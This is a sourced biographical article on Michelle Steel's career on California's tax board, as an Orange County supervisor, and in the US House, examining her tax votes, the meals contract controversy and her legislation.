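# Michelle Steel's public career, from California's tax board to Congress

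## What did Michelle Steel do on California's elected tax board?

Michelle Steel is a California Republican who has held elected office in state, county and federal government. Her first elected post was on the State Board of Equalization, California's elected tax board. She served there for eight years and became known for opposing taxes. The dates of her elected offices below come from the Catt Center's *Michelle Steel*, an archive entry at Iowa State University.

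- 2007–2015: California State Board of Equalization, third district
- 2015–2021: Orange County Board of Supervisors
- 2021–2025: US House of Representatives, for the 48th district until 2023 and then the 45th
- since August 2026: US ambassador to South Korea

Steel rose through Republican politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Little Change Expected for State Equalization Board*, a preview of the 2006 races, describes her as a "Republican Party activist". Her official county biography, reproduced in Grabien's *Michelle Steel*, lists appointed seats on the Los Angeles airport and fire commissions, the California World Trade Commission and a presidential advisory commission on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. Elevate PAC's profile, *Michelle Steel (CA-45)*, says she also served in the Bush administration, which probably means the presidential commission. At the end of 2005, Claude Parrish,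 who held the board's third-district seat and could not run again because of term limits, hired her as his deputy.

### The board before 2017

The Board of Equalization is a state body. It had four members from districts of roughly equal population, and the state controller, California's elected chief fiscal officer, automatically held the fifth seat. On her official web page, Steel put the population of her district at more than eight million, in Los Angeles, Orange, Imperial, Riverside, San Bernardino and San Diego counties. California is the only state that elects its tax commission, according to the California Department of Finance's *California State Board of Equalization Evaluation* (2017).

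During Steel's tenure, the board administered more than 30 taxes and fees. These brought in $60.5 billion in the 2014–15 fiscal year, over 30 percent of state revenue. Sales and use taxes made up $52.1 billion of that total. Buyers owe use tax on goods when the seller has not charged sales tax. A separate agency, the Franchise Tax Board, administered the income tax.

The members also acted as judges in tax disputes. A business could appeal its sales tax bill to them, although the board itself ran that tax, and people or companies that had lost income tax disputes with the Franchise Tax Board could also appeal. The five members decided these cases by majority vote. The California State Board of Equalization's *State Board of Equalization Meeting* (2015), a record of decisions from the December after Steel left, lists each member's vote by name. In one sales tax case, four members voted to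 grant a company's petition in part, and the controller voted against it.

Steel promised that as a judge she would presume a taxpayer "innocent, until proven guilty", and that as an administrator she would oppose every new tax and tax increase that came before the board. The first promise could be tested by going through eight years of appeals, since the votes are recorded by name. The second is easier to check. However, she usually lacked the support to win votes on taxes, because Republicans won two of the four district seats in both 2006 and 2010, and a Democratic controller gave Democrats a third vote.

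### Her elections in 2006 and 2010

The third district was mostly Republican, so the June 2006 primary mattered more than the November election. Steel's main rival was Ray Haynes, a departing state Assembly member and former state senator. According to Mitzelfelt's *Steel, Haynes Ready for ‘Taxing’ Race*, a post on the political blog FlashReport, Steel had $450,000 in cash on hand and Haynes had $27,000. Steel had also secured 11 of the 16 major slates, which are mailings that recommend candidates to voters.

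The post as Parrish's deputy also gave Steel a job title to print on the ballot, "Equalization Boardmember's Deputy". The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2006 that Parrish had demoted Marcus Frishman, his deputy of eight years, on December 30, 2005, cut Frishman's pay by 31 percent and hired Steel as the replacement. Steel resigned on March 31, and Parrish gave Frishman the job back the next day. While demoted, Frishman also worked on Steel's campaign. One of her primary opponents accused her of arranging all this to look more experienced than she was.

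Steel won the primary with 206,546 votes (37.8 percent) to Haynes's 184,417 (33.7 percent), according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2006). Three other Republicans split the rest. One of them, Steve Petruzzo, an auditor who worked for the board, took 89,497 votes, about four times the gap between Steel and Haynes. Steel later told Katy Grimes, in *O.C. Sup Michelle Steel Wants to Take Orange County Back* (2020), "I was a housewife running against a prominent Senator and won," a description that omits the money and the deputy's title.

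Steel won both general elections by wide margins, beating the Democrat Mary Christian-Heising 57.0 percent to 38.5 in November 2006 and 54.9 to 34.6 in 2010. Her share fell, but her lead grew by almost two points, because more minor-party candidates took votes from both of them.

### The fuel tax swap

California charges a sales tax on gasoline, which is a percentage of the price, and an excise tax, which is a fixed number of cents per gallon. In March 2010, with the state budget short of money, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the two bills that make up the fuel tax swap, which was meant to free money for the general budget. They cut the sales tax on gasoline to 2.25 percent and raised the excise tax so that drivers would pay the same in total. George Runner, the board's other Republican from 2011, told SCVNews, a local news site, that the swap was the only way the state could take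 money from the road fund.

Keeping the total the same took yearly arithmetic, and the law gave that job to the Board of Equalization. East County Magazine's *Gas Tax Reduced by State* (2014) sets out the method. By March 1 each year the board had to fix the excise rate for the twelve months from July 1, starting from forecasts of the price of gasoline and the number of gallons drivers would buy. In outline, the part of the excise tax that replaced the old sales tax came to:

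(sales tax given up on the forecast sales, plus or minus the error in the previous year's estimate) ÷ forecast gallons

As a hypothetical example, if the swap cut sales tax by five cents on the dollar, the board would have to add 20 cents of excise tax per gallon at a forecast price of $4.00, or 17.5 cents at $3.50. If the forecast was too low, drivers paid less than they would have under the old law, and the board raised the next year's rate to recover the difference.

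On February 28, 2013, the board voted 3–2 to raise the rate by 3.5 cents, from 36 to 39.5 cents a gallon, or about 53 cents on a 15-gallon tank. Steel and Runner voted no, and Runner called it a tax increase of more than half a billion dollars. The formula then produced a lower rate, and on February 25, 2014, the board voted to return to 36 cents. The vote was 5–0, according to Runner's newsletter in SCVNews. Steel, by then the board's vice chair, announced "good news for California taxpayers".

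Her 2013 vote kept her pledge to the letter, but whether it made sense is debatable. The board said at the time that state law required the adjustment (East County Magazine, *Gasoline Excise Tax to Increase 3.5 Cents on July 1, 2013*, 2013). On that view, the members were applying a formula and had no tax policy to decide. A third no vote would have put the board in breach of its March 1 deadline without changing the law. If the formula worked as intended, the extra 3.5 cents replaced sales tax that drivers had stopped paying, so calling it a tax increase is incomplete, as is calling the 2014 change a tax cut.

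Steel argued that the legislature should repeal the whole arrangement. In *BOE Votes to Cut Gas Excise Tax By 10 Percent* (the cut was closer to 9 percent), posted on FlashReport on the day of the 2014 vote, she called the swap a scheme to move transportation money into the general fund. She said the board was setting rates by "a guessing game" because gasoline prices are so hard to predict, and that drivers could see rates rise and fall sharply as a result. Runner made a similar argument before the vote in SCVNews' *BOE Staff Proposes 3.5c/Gallon Cut to Gas Taxes*, saying that the board had not created the scheme and that even tax professionals struggled to understand it.

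Her objection to guesswork has some merit. The rate rose 3.5 cents and fell by the same amount within a year, which is the kind of swing she was complaining about. But forecasts are no more reliable when they lead to a lower rate, and she voted for the lower rate. Her objection is a good argument for repeal, but the pledge is what explains why a member should apply the formula in one year and refuse to in another.

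Her county biography also credits her with leading a successful fight in 2008 against an "iTax", a $500 million tax on digital downloads, but it gives no vote or other detail that would show what part she played.

### Security deposits and the $400 million claim

Steel's best-documented work on the board concerned security deposits that it should have returned to businesses. New businesses often had to leave between $2,000 and $50,000 with the board to guarantee that they would pay their sales tax. The law required the board to release a business's deposit after three years of perfect payment.

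After a call from a San Diego business owner, Steel looked into how the board refunded businesses' deposits. She published the results in January 2008 in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Big deposit, no return*. The board required deposits from about 30,000 businesses and held $436 million, of which more than $38.8 million was overdue for release. In her district, it owed over $4 million to more than 600 businesses, some of which had waited over four years. She described an Orange County businessman whose refund was a year overdue when the agency contacted him for an audit. He passed but still didn't get his deposit back. She pointed out that a taxpayer who paid late owed an immediate 10 percent penalty, plus interest.

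By the time she wrote, the board had returned more than $5.5 million statewide. Staff were reviewing the deposit accounts in her district and planned to check eligible ones every month. She wanted the board to do the same reviews across the state and immediately release everything due.

Nobody seems to have published a final figure for how much of the $38.8 million businesses eventually got. Steel's county biography gives the number of refunds as over 5,500, "worth upwards of $50,000 each". The typical refund must have been smaller, because $50,000 was the top of the range and 5,500 refunds of that size would come to $275 million. The count is more believable, since $38.8 million divided by 5,500 is about $7,000 a business, close to the average overdue refund in her district. So the board may well have paid most of what it owed, though that is an inference from two rough numbers.

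In December 2013, the board voted 5–0 to stop automatically requiring security deposits from new corporations and limited liability companies, and to require them only from businesses with a record or high risk of non-payment. Steel's county biography credits her with "eliminating" the program. SCVNews' *Runner BOE Ends Security Deposit Requirements for Most Businesses* (2013) presents the vote as George Runner's achievement and includes praise from a small-business lobby. Runner called the change his top priority since his election in 2010. Steel had taken up the refunds before Runner joined the board, but her 2008 article asked for prompt repayment, not an end to deposits. Because the vote was unanimous, the result may not have depended on either of them.

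At that point the state held nearly $300 million in security, of which about $67 million was cash or something close to it. The rest was surety bonds and personal guarantees, which are promises to pay. After a review, Runner reported in Fox and Hounds Daily's *California Returning Millions to Business Owners* that nearly 10,000 accounts with $95.4 million in security qualified for release, though the cash part was much smaller. In April 2014 the board began mailing $27.6 million to more than 5,000 businesses, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *State returns $27.6 million in security deposits to 5,000 businesses* (2014) and the Associated Press (2014).

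These numbers can be compared with a claim Steel made later, when she was in Congress. Michelle Steel for Congress' *Meet Michelle*, her campaign biography, says she "led an effort to return over $400 million back to California taxpayers" while on the board, but gives no breakdown. The 2020 interview with Grimes ties the $400 million to the deposits, also without a calculation, and nobody appears to have published one elsewhere.

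The known refunds total far less than the claimed "over $400 million". All of the $38.8 million overdue in 2008 plus all of the $95.4 million released after the 2013 vote comes to about $134 million, a third of the claim, and at most $66 million of that was cash. The claimed figure closely resembles the $436 million in Steel's 2008 article, but that was everything the board held, and less than a tenth of it was overdue.

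The $400 million claim could be true if it counts all the security the board released over eight years. Deposits were due for return after three years, so the board would have routinely released a great deal of security in that time, quite possibly more than $400 million. Her county biography is consistent with this reading, as it mentions "hundreds of millions" returned on time after procedures changed. But the law would already have required the board to return most of that security, and if the mix was anything like that of 2013, most of it was bonds and guarantees, so releasing it involved no payment. The board's minutes from 2008 to 2013 may contain a better answer. For now, Steel can fairly claim to have exposed $38.8 million in late refunds, but there is no visible support for the $400 million figure.

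### The inquiries and the loss of powers

Steel left the board in January 2015 for county office. That November the state controller, Betty Yee, published a review of the board's accounts. Bloomberg BNA's *California SBOE Audit Leads to Senior Staff Changes* (2015) gives the review period as July 1, 2013, to April 30, 2015, and Steel was a member for 18 of those 22 months. Yee's office had noticed unexplained growth in a fund and traced it to misallocated money, according to CapRadio's *Audit Finds Problems With State Tax Disbursements* (2015). The state's general fund had received $47.8 million too much, at the expense of other funds. Reviewers also found salary advances with no evidence of a manager's approval.

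The California State Controller's Office announced the findings in a press release, *CA Controller Yee Finds Widespread Deficiencies in State Board of Equalization* (2015), which describes failures by accounting staff and weak controls but does not name Steel. Board members shared responsibility for oversight. Yee had held the first-district seat until she became controller in January 2015, so she had served with Steel for most of the period she was criticizing. The board's executive director, Cynthia Bridges, gave up day-to-day management, partly because of the review.

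The most damaging inquiry came from the Department of Finance in March 2017. It examined staff assignments from July 2013 to November 2016 and outreach spending from 2010–11 to 2015–16, so it too overlaps with Steel's second term. Its evaluators found that some members had pulled employees away from collecting taxes to work in their offices or at public events, in breach of the state budget law. The board reported 47 reassignments to members' activities, 12 of them from revenue-generating jobs, which the budget law protected. Annual spending on member-directed outreach rose from about $0.9 million to almost $3 million, and the evaluators thought even that was an undercount.

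The California Department of Finance report names no board member, and its findings neither clear Steel nor implicate her. Its district numbers can be misleading because California redrew the districts in January 2015. The "District 3" that accounts for 21 of the 47 reassignments, and for many of the worst examples, is a Los Angeles seat, not the one Steel held. San Diego, which had been in her district, is now in District 4. The report lists nine reassignments in District 4 and notes that the seat changed hands during the period, but it doesn't divide the nine between the two members. The outreach figures are totals for the whole board.

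Yee responded the next day with a statement from the California State Controller's Office (2017), urging the legislature to take tax collection and auditing away from the board and leave it to hear appeals. Governor Jerry Brown called for an investigation and restricted the board's hiring and spending, according to the news story *Jerry Brown calls for probe into troubled tax board*. The legislature then went further than Yee had asked. From July 2017 a new state department took over the sales tax and most of the board's other work, and a separate office took over nearly all the appeals.

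The board still exists, with four elected members and the controller. Sally J. Lieber, its current chair, lists its remaining responsibilities as property taxes, the alcoholic beverage tax and the tax on insurers. California set up the board in 1879 to make property tax assessments uniform across the state.

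## What did she do as an Orange County supervisor?

In January 2015 Steel moved from the tax board to the Orange County Board of Supervisors, whose five elected members govern about 3.2 million people. They pass the county budget, approve larger contracts, write local ordinances, appoint the county's health officer and run John Wayne Airport. According to Weaver's *Forensic Audit of County Contracts* (2026), which the county commissioned from an outside firm, supervisors should set strategy and oversee staff but leave purchasing decisions to them.

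Steel represented the coastal second district, which included Newport Beach, Huntington Beach, Seal Beach, Costa Mesa, Cypress, La Palma, Los Alamitos, most of Fountain Valley and some smaller inland areas.

The supervisors choose a chair from among themselves, who runs the meetings but has one vote like the other supervisors. Steel chaired the board in 2017 and again from January 14, 2020, until she left for Congress on January 3, 2021.

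### Elections and the years before the pandemic

County races in California have no party labels on the ballot, and a candidate who wins a majority in June avoids a November runoff. Steel came close to a majority in June 2014. OC Political (2014), a right-of-center blog, put her lead over Allan Mansoor, a Republican state assemblyman, at 25 points. In November she beat him by 78,883 votes to 47,673, with 62.3 percent of the vote, according to Ballot Book's *Orange County* results page.

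She had raised more money than Mansoor, and a public safety union's political committee spent another $100,000 to support her in October. The late money probably changed little, given her lead in June. In UCI School of Social Sciences' *Late money in District 2 supervisorial race* (2014), the political scientist Mark Petracca said that last-minute spending in general no longer had the effect it once did.

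Steel won her second term outright in June 2018 with 63.4 percent of the vote. Brendon Perkins, a Democrat, took 24.6 percent, and Michael Mahony, a Libertarian, took 12.0 percent.

During that campaign, her office used county money to invite 16,000 voters to a "community coffee" with her and the district attorney, Tony Rackauckas. Both were seeking re-election, and their host was running for a city council. Her staff knew that the house had room for only 50 people. State law bars officials from using public money for mailers that promote their re-election, with an exception for constituent events. That exception would have been a weak defense, because her office invited 320 voters for every place in the house.

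Three of her four colleagues criticized the mailing, according to the nonprofit newsroom LAist's investigation *As an OC supervisor, Michelle Steel awarded a $1.2M pandemic meals contract*. One of them, Todd Spitzer, who was running against Rackauckas, called it "a campaign mailer". After ethics watchdogs threatened to sue, Steel used campaign funds to pay for further mailers. The printer was DTN Tech, which later won her district's meals contract.

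In March 2018 Steel supported the vote by the board, then all Republican, to join the Trump administration's lawsuit against California's sanctuary law, which limits how much local police can help federal immigration agents. That year she also proposed defunding the county's Office of Independent Review, which oversees the sheriff and the district attorney. The Yappie, a newsletter on Asian American politics, links the proposal to accusations that two of her political allies had run an illegal jail informant program.

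President Trump appointed her in 2019 to the President's Advisory Commission on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

### The 2020 mask dispute

In early April 2020 Supervisor Andrew Do proposed requiring masks for food workers, but no colleague seconded the motion. A week later the board recommended masks. On April 21 it voted 3–2, with Steel and Supervisor Don Wagner opposed, to require face coverings for employees who deal with the public in grocery stores, pharmacies, gas stations and restaurants.

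Do argued that a cashier cannot stay six feet away from customers and may meet hundreds of them in a shift, according to KFI AM 640's *OC Supervisors Vote To Require Face Coverings For Many Retail Employees* (2020). Steel said "We have to be consistent here" and suggested turning the ordinance into an unenforceable resolution. So at that point she objected to requiring masks but was still willing to recommend them. The following week the board unanimously approved guidelines for businesses that she and Wagner had drafted.

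On May 23 the county health officer, Dr. Nichole Quick, ordered everyone to wear a face covering in public. That same day, the state gave the county permission to reopen more businesses. Quick did not need a board vote, because the supervisors' emergency declaration in February had given her wide powers.

At the board's May 26 meeting, Steel questioned whether masks worked at all. She asked Dr. Clayton Chau, director of the county's Health Care Agency, for "science-based" evidence, according to Voice of OC (2020), a nonprofit local newsroom. Chau cited federal guidance and said that masks protect other people, since someone without symptoms may still be infected. He also said the county needed some protection as businesses reopened. By then 131 residents had died and 269 were in hospital, and hospitalizations were rising. Wagner instead objected that elected supervisors should debate the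 policy rather than leave it to "so-called experts". The sheriff said his deputies would not enforce the order.

During public comments, someone read aloud what they said was Quick's home address. Steel brought this up later in the meeting, praised Quick's work and condemned the personal attacks. Two days later, she said that "it is never appropriate to intimidate or threaten violence", as Cabrera reported in *OC officials condemn death threat to county health officer* (2020).

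Quick resigned in early June. Voice of OC mentions the questioning by Steel and Wagner and the pushback from residents as background to her departure. In a statement KQED quoted, the county's medical association blamed "personal threats and willful ignorance by some members of our community". Steel had helped put pressure on Quick's order, but she had also denounced the threats.

Chau took over as health officer and at first kept the order. Steel objected that the county's positive rate was "actually going down", Voice of OC reported. The rate, which is the share of tests that come back positive, stood at 4.3 percent, well below the state's limit of 8. But it can fall simply because more healthy people get tested. The county's chief executive pointed out that hospitalizations, which had reached 304, were still growing.

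Steel and Wagner also cited earlier advice from the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Chau replied that both bodies now recommended masks, according to MyNewsLA. That was a good answer because the supervisors were relying on outdated advice.

Even so, Chau soon reduced the order to a strong recommendation. Local doctors and disease experts argued that the county should have kept the order (UCI News, *OC Medical Association, disease experts argue county supervisors should have kept mask*, 2020). The county's change had little effect after June 18, when the state imposed its own mask order.

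Later that month the number of infected people in hospital reached 349, the highest daily count so far. Wagner asked whether that included people who had come in for something else, such as a heart attack, and Steel said, "We have to see those numbers." Chau said that hospitals did not count those patients separately and that there were few of them, but he had no exact figure, Voice of OC reported.

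### John Wayne Airport

The airport and many of the homes under its flight paths were in Steel's district. Private planes there depend on fixed-base operators, companies that sell fuel, maintenance and hangar space. In 2017 the board kept one operator, Atlantic Aviation, and replaced another with ACI Jet. According to an opinion column in Voice of OC (2019), the county's evaluation panel had ranked ACI Jet fifth of six bidders.

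The county then planned to rebuild the private side of the airport, which Newport Beach feared would bring more jets. According to the City of Newport Beach's *General Aviation Improvement Program*, Supervisor Do proposed limiting some types of aircraft, but county staff concluded that this would break federal law, and Steel drafted a new proposal.

On August 11, 2020, the board chose ACI Jet by 4–1 and Clay Lacy Aviation by 3–2 to run the two main sites. Steel voted for both. Atlantic lost its place although it scored highest in the county's evaluation, according to aviation publication AIN's *Orange County Supervisors Award FBO Leases at SNA* (2020). Atlantic had faced allegations that it colluded with another operator to keep fuel prices high. On September 15, the board approved 35-year leases, unanimously for ACI Jet and 4–1 for Clay Lacy.

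Residents and Newport Beach officials had asked the board to write limits on operating hours into the leases and to ban a new facility that might attract larger, noisier jets. The supervisors refused, relying on the county's lawyer, who said federal law did not allow such terms, and on written promises from the companies, Voice of OC reported. Wagner, who preferred Atlantic, called the process "very much not transparent". Steel disagreed, saying the board had approved the plan for the operators the year before, according to MyNewsLA.

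Harley Rouda, the Democratic congressman she was trying to unseat, attacked her for taking money from ACI Jet. The company's employees and executives had given her congressional campaign $19,600, according to a Voice of OC article reproduced in DCCC's *Michelle Steel Caught In Private Plane Pay to Play Scheme* (2020). The DCCC, the House Democrats' campaign committee, accused her of steering the contract to a donor. Steel did not respond to Voice of OC's calls and messages, and she seems never to have publicly addressed the donations.

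The donations were real, but the Democrats relied on their timing and had no evidence of a deal. ACI Jet would have won without her vote, since it had one to spare in August and unanimous support in September. Her vote did decide the August choice of Clay Lacy over Atlantic, but Rouda complained about a different contract.

### The seniors' meals contract

In June 2020 the board set up the Nutrition Gap Program, which used federal relief money to feed older people and people with disabilities. Each supervisor directed $1.2 million in their own district and could choose the vendor and the price without competitive bids or a public vote. Spitzer, by then the district attorney, later called this arrangement a "horrible mistake by the board".

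Steel's district picked DTN Tech, a marketing and printing company that had never run a publicly funded meals program and was also printing mail for her congressional campaign. LAist published the story shortly before the November 2024 election, with a comparison of the contracts in all five districts.

| District and supervisor | Main vendor | Price per meal | How people got the meals |
|---|---|---|---|
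| 1, Andrew Do | Hand to Hand Relief Organization | about $16–17 at the contract minimum | delivery |
| 2, Michelle Steel | DTN Tech | about $24 | pickup |
| 3, Don Wagner | city governments; AgeWell Senior Services | about $11 (AgeWell) | delivery |
| 4, Doug Chaffee | Meals on Wheels | under $8 | delivery |
| 5, Lisa Bartlett | 2-1-1 Orange County | about $7.50, frozen | delivery |

DTN distributed 49,762 meals for the $1.2 million, an average of $24.11 each. Restaurants received $1.08 million of that, or $21.70 a meal, and DTN kept $120,000 for running the program.

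Weaver traced the contract's price of $22 a meal to Great Plates Delivered, a state program that paid restaurants to cook for older people and that Steel's district had used as a model. The state allowed up to $66 a day for three meals, including delivery, or $22 each. On September 1, 2020, the county changed DTN's contract to require people to pick up their meals, because drivers could cost as much as half of the $22, but it kept the price the same. Steel's district was therefore paying the state's maximum for a delivered meal without getting delivery, while vendors in three other districts delivered meals to people's homes for half as much or less.

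Steel told LAist that she wanted to feed people and help restaurants survive. Her campaign spokesman, Lance Trover, said she chose DTN because it had experience in logistics and events and because the county already used it and had vetted it. He said her campaign paid the full market rate for its mail and that the two jobs were unrelated. DTN's chief executive, Serena Nguyen, defended the price as "quality over quantity".

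The aim of helping restaurants explains part of the cost, and 90 percent of the money went to them. But LAist found that at least two-thirds of the restaurants' share went to businesses that had hired DTN as a printer. Nguyen said Steel's office chose the restaurants from applications open to any restaurant in the district.

Tom Umberg, a Democratic state senator, called the contract a "misuse of funds". Janet Nguyen, a Republican state senator, asked the county to freeze its dealings with DTN and audit them. Trover accused the critics of lying and said that Steel would welcome another audit, according to LAist's *State senators criticize Michelle Steel’s awarding of meal funds*.

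These critics alleged that Steel overpaid, hired a company with no relevant experience and favored a political ally. They did not accuse her of taking a bribe or accuse DTN of billing for meals it never provided.

In a separate case, Supervisor Andrew Do admitted taking more than $550,000 in bribes connected to meals contracts in his own district. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bribery and was sentenced to five years in prison. Much of the money had gone through Viet America Society, a nonprofit that his daughter helped lead, which did not provide all the meals the county paid for. Prosecutors accused no other supervisor of misusing meal funds.

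In February 2025 LAist reported that county auditors had referred Steel's contract to the district attorney, then corrected the story in *OC waived key oversight of contracts during COVID*. The auditors had referred a different DTN contract, worth $25,000, which Do had awarded.

Steel's campaign said that DTN had passed an audit, referring to one the company submitted in May 2024, about three years late. It found no problems with how DTN carried out the contract, but audits of this kind do not examine whether the price was reasonable or whether the company was chosen fairly.

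Weaver's March 2026 review confirmed that $22 was more than double the price in other districts, although that does not hold for Do's contracts at their minimum. It also found that DTN had accounted properly for the money. Steel's congressional campaign paid DTN $630,296 between 2019 and 2024, including $185,399 in 2020, but Weaver found no evidence that this work had won DTN the meals contract. DTN told the auditors that District 2 had approached it because of its earlier printing and event work there. LAist had dated DTN's work for the county to Steel's 2018 mailers, but Weaver dated it to at least 2012, which supports Trover's description of an existing contractor.

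Weaver could not compel outsiders to hand over documents or give interviews, so its finding is weaker than a full clearance. The Fullerton Observer (2026) reported that Katrina Foley, who succeeded Steel on the board, still saw "unresolved questions" about DTN after the audit came out.

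## What did she do in the House of Representatives?

Steel served two terms in the House of Representatives, from January 2021 to January 2025. Democrats controlled the House during her first term and Republicans during her second. This made a big difference to her bills, because the majority party largely decides which ones get a committee vote and which reach the floor.

She introduced at least 54 bills. *Bills Sponsored by Michelle Steel (R-Calif.)*, from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, lists 22 in her first term, and ProPublica had counted 32 more by spring 2024. Only one bill she sponsored seems to have become law, and it named a post office. Most bills in Congress die in committee, so the number that became law is, alone, weak evidence of how hard she worked.

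### Committee seats

Steel sat on the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Committee on Education and Labor in 2021 and 2022, according to her office. The transportation committee handles federal policy on railroads, highways and ports, so she could speak and vote on rail funding before it reached the full House. The education committee covers schools, universities and labor law.

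In 2023 she gave up her transportation seat for one on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes federal tax law and handles trade and much of Medicare. She also joined its Health Subcommittee. ProPublica lists her as 21st in rank among the 25 Republicans on Ways and Means, so she could vote on every tax bill but had little say over the agenda. She kept her seat on the education committee, which Republicans had renamed the Committee on Education and the Workforce.

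Her third seat that term was on the Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee could investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it could not send bills to the House floor, so members had to introduce their proposals separately. In May 2024, for example, Steel introduced a bill to make the Pentagon consider Taiwan for closer cooperation on defense manufacturing, according to The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation.

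### High-speed rail

Steel introduced the *Stop the High-Speed Money Pit Act* (U.S. Congress, 2021) on March 1, 2021, two months after taking office. Its one operative sentence would have barred federal financial assistance to California for any high-speed rail project "the same or substantially similar" to the one in a 2009 agreement between the state and the Federal Railroad Administration. The words "substantially similar" would have made it hard for the state to revive the line under a new agreement.

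Steel argued that the high-speed rail project between Los Angeles and San Francisco had failed. In *Stop the High-Speed Money Pit Act* (2021), a web page from her office promoting the bill, she said that the line's cost had grown from about $33 billion to more than $100 billion. The line was supposed to be running by 2020, but no section was in operation. These are good reasons to distrust the state's estimates, but whether Washington should have stopped paying also depends on what the remaining money would buy, which the page doesn't estimate.

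The bill had 13 cosponsors, all Republicans, including Kevin McCarthy, the party's leader in the House. The day after she introduced it, the transportation committee sent it to its railroads subcommittee, and ProPublica records no action after that.

In April 2021 Steel also signed a letter asking the transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, to justify any further money for the line, according to *Members of Congress Ask Secretary Buttigieg to Justify Federal Funds* (2021), from Rick Crawford's office. In August she proposed adding the same ban to the infrastructure bill, in an amendment that appears on the House Rules Committee's website. She voted against the bill, which the House passed without her amendment. Another member introduced a similar ban in January 2025, after Steel had left the House, and Congress Docket's *H.R. 213* shows it still in committee.

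### Foreign gifts to universities

The DETERRENT Act got further than any of her other major bills. Federal law already requires universities to report foreign gifts and contracts worth more than $250,000. Steel's bill would have lowered the threshold to $50,000, and to zero for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to *DETERRENT Act Passes House*, an update from NAICU, an association of private colleges. For example, a university would have had to report a $60,000 contract with a French company, which is below the current threshold, and even a $500 gift from China.

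The bill also restricted contracts with the four countries, made some universities disclose foreign investments in their endowments, and required certain faculty and staff to report foreign gifts and contracts. The faculty rule drew some of the sharpest criticism. One opponent argued in the House debate that it would put professors' information in a public database even if they had done nothing wrong, according to the Congressional Record (2023). The same speaker warned of discrimination and said the burden would discourage universities from doing research with foreign partners.

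That objection is stronger against the database than against the lower thresholds, because a university can report a contract without exposing an individual professor to suspicion. But lower thresholds mean more paperwork, and a threshold of zero would produce many reports about trivial sums.

GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists Steel as the bill's sponsor. She introduced it on October 11, 2023, and her cosponsors included Virginia Foxx, who chaired the education committee. The House passed it on December 6 by 246 to 170. Republicans held at most 222 seats, so at least 24 Democrats must have voted for it.

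The timing helped because, as NAICU noted, the House had free time that week, with no spending bills to debate and negotiations on the annual defense bill running late. The Senate received the DETERRENT Act the next day but never voted on it. In March 2025 the House voted 241 to 169 to pass a new version sponsored by Michael Baumgartner, a Washington state Republican. Thirty-one Democrats supported it, according to NAICU's *House Passes DETERRENT Act Again*.

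### Telehealth and health savings accounts

Steel's Telehealth Expansion Act dealt with a narrow problem in tax law. A health savings account lets people set aside untaxed money for medical bills, but only if they have a high-deductible insurance plan. In 2023 that meant a deductible of at least $1,500 for one person or $3,000 for a family. Apart from preventive care and a few other exceptions, such a plan cannot pay for treatment until the patient has spent the full deductible. If it paid for a video appointment before then, its members could no longer put money in their accounts.

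Congress made a temporary exception for telehealth in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and renewed it twice. The first renewal came late and left many plans without the exception from January to March 2022. Steel's bill would have made the exception permanent.

The House Ways and Means Committee's *Telehealth Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) reports that the committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 12 on June 7, 2023. All 25 Republicans and five Democrats voted for it. The committee estimated that it would reduce federal revenue by $5.1 billion through 2033.

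Richard Neal, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that 86 percent of the benefit would go to families making $100,000 or more. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the same share for 2025, but about 77 percent for 2033, when the total tax saving would be more than twice as large. Neal's figure is therefore too high for the period as a whole, though most of the benefit would still go to people with higher incomes.

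Neal also said that high deductibles make people put off care, and that Congress should not make these plans more attractive. Brad Schneider, a Democrat who voted for the bill, replied in effect that people already on such plans still needed access to telehealth, which he believed saved lives. Both arguments can be right. The tax estimate does not count the value of the appointments, which may matter more than the tax break to a patient making $40,000. But if the plans improve, more people could choose them and then face large bills for other treatment.

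The bill went onto the House calendar on June 13, 2023, but never got a floor vote (Plural, *Telehealth Expansion Act of 2023*). Congress made the exception permanent in July 2025, in section 71306 of that year's tax law (Alliance for Connected Care, *Health Policy in Action HDHP Telehealth*, 2025), and the IRS (2025) issued guidance on it that December. Steel had worked for the change, but her own bill did not become law, and she had left Congress six months before the exception was made permanent.

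### The post office bill

The bill that did become law renamed the post office at 9317 Bolsa Avenue in Westminster the "Little Saigon Vietnam War Veterans Memorial Post Office". Little Saigon is Orange County's large Vietnamese American community. Steel introduced the bill in April 2024 with support from both parties, including the Democrats Adam Schiff and Barbara Lee, according to the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8057* (2024). The House passed it in September and the Senate on December 19. President Biden signed it into law as Public Law 118-248 (2025) on January 4, 2025, the day after Steel's term ended.

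She also cosponsored the Social Security Fairness Act, which became law a day later, according to Bill Sponsor, another legislative tracking site. It ended rules that had reduced Social Security benefits for many retired public employees. Cosponsoring a bill takes much less work than sponsoring one, and this one had broad support, passing the House by 327 to 75.

### How she voted

Steel did not vote on whether to certify the 2020 presidential election. The House voted on objections to the results from Arizona and Pennsylvania on the night of January 6, 2021, after rioters had stormed the Capitol. Steel was in quarantine with COVID-19, and the rules for counting electoral votes did not let another member vote for her, according to the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress. Most House Republicans voted for at least one objection, but the roll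 calls don't show whether Steel would have done the same.

She was back on January 13 to vote against President Trump's second impeachment, which the House approved by 232 to 197, with ten Republicans in favor. In February she voted against the American Rescue Plan, President Biden's $1.9 trillion pandemic relief bill, as did every other House Republican who voted.

She also opposed the Equality Act, which would have added sexual orientation and gender identity to federal civil rights law. In July 2022 she voted against the Respect for Marriage Act, which requires the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages. She voted against the final version in December, when it passed 258 to 169 with the support of 39 Republicans.

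Her clearest break with her party came in June 2021, when she was one of 49 House Republicans who voted to repeal the 2002 authorization for the war in Iraq, which most of the party voted to keep. She broke with most Republicans again in December 2023 by voting to expel George Santos, a New York Republican facing federal fraud charges. But she also worked with party leaders, serving in her first term on the Republican whip team, which helps them count and win votes.

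By December 2022 Steel had sided with President Biden in 21 percent of the votes on which he had taken a public position. This figure gives routine bills that both parties supported the same weight as major bills that divided them, so it does not mean that she agreed with a fifth of his program. It also covers only her first term, when Democrats chose most of the bills.

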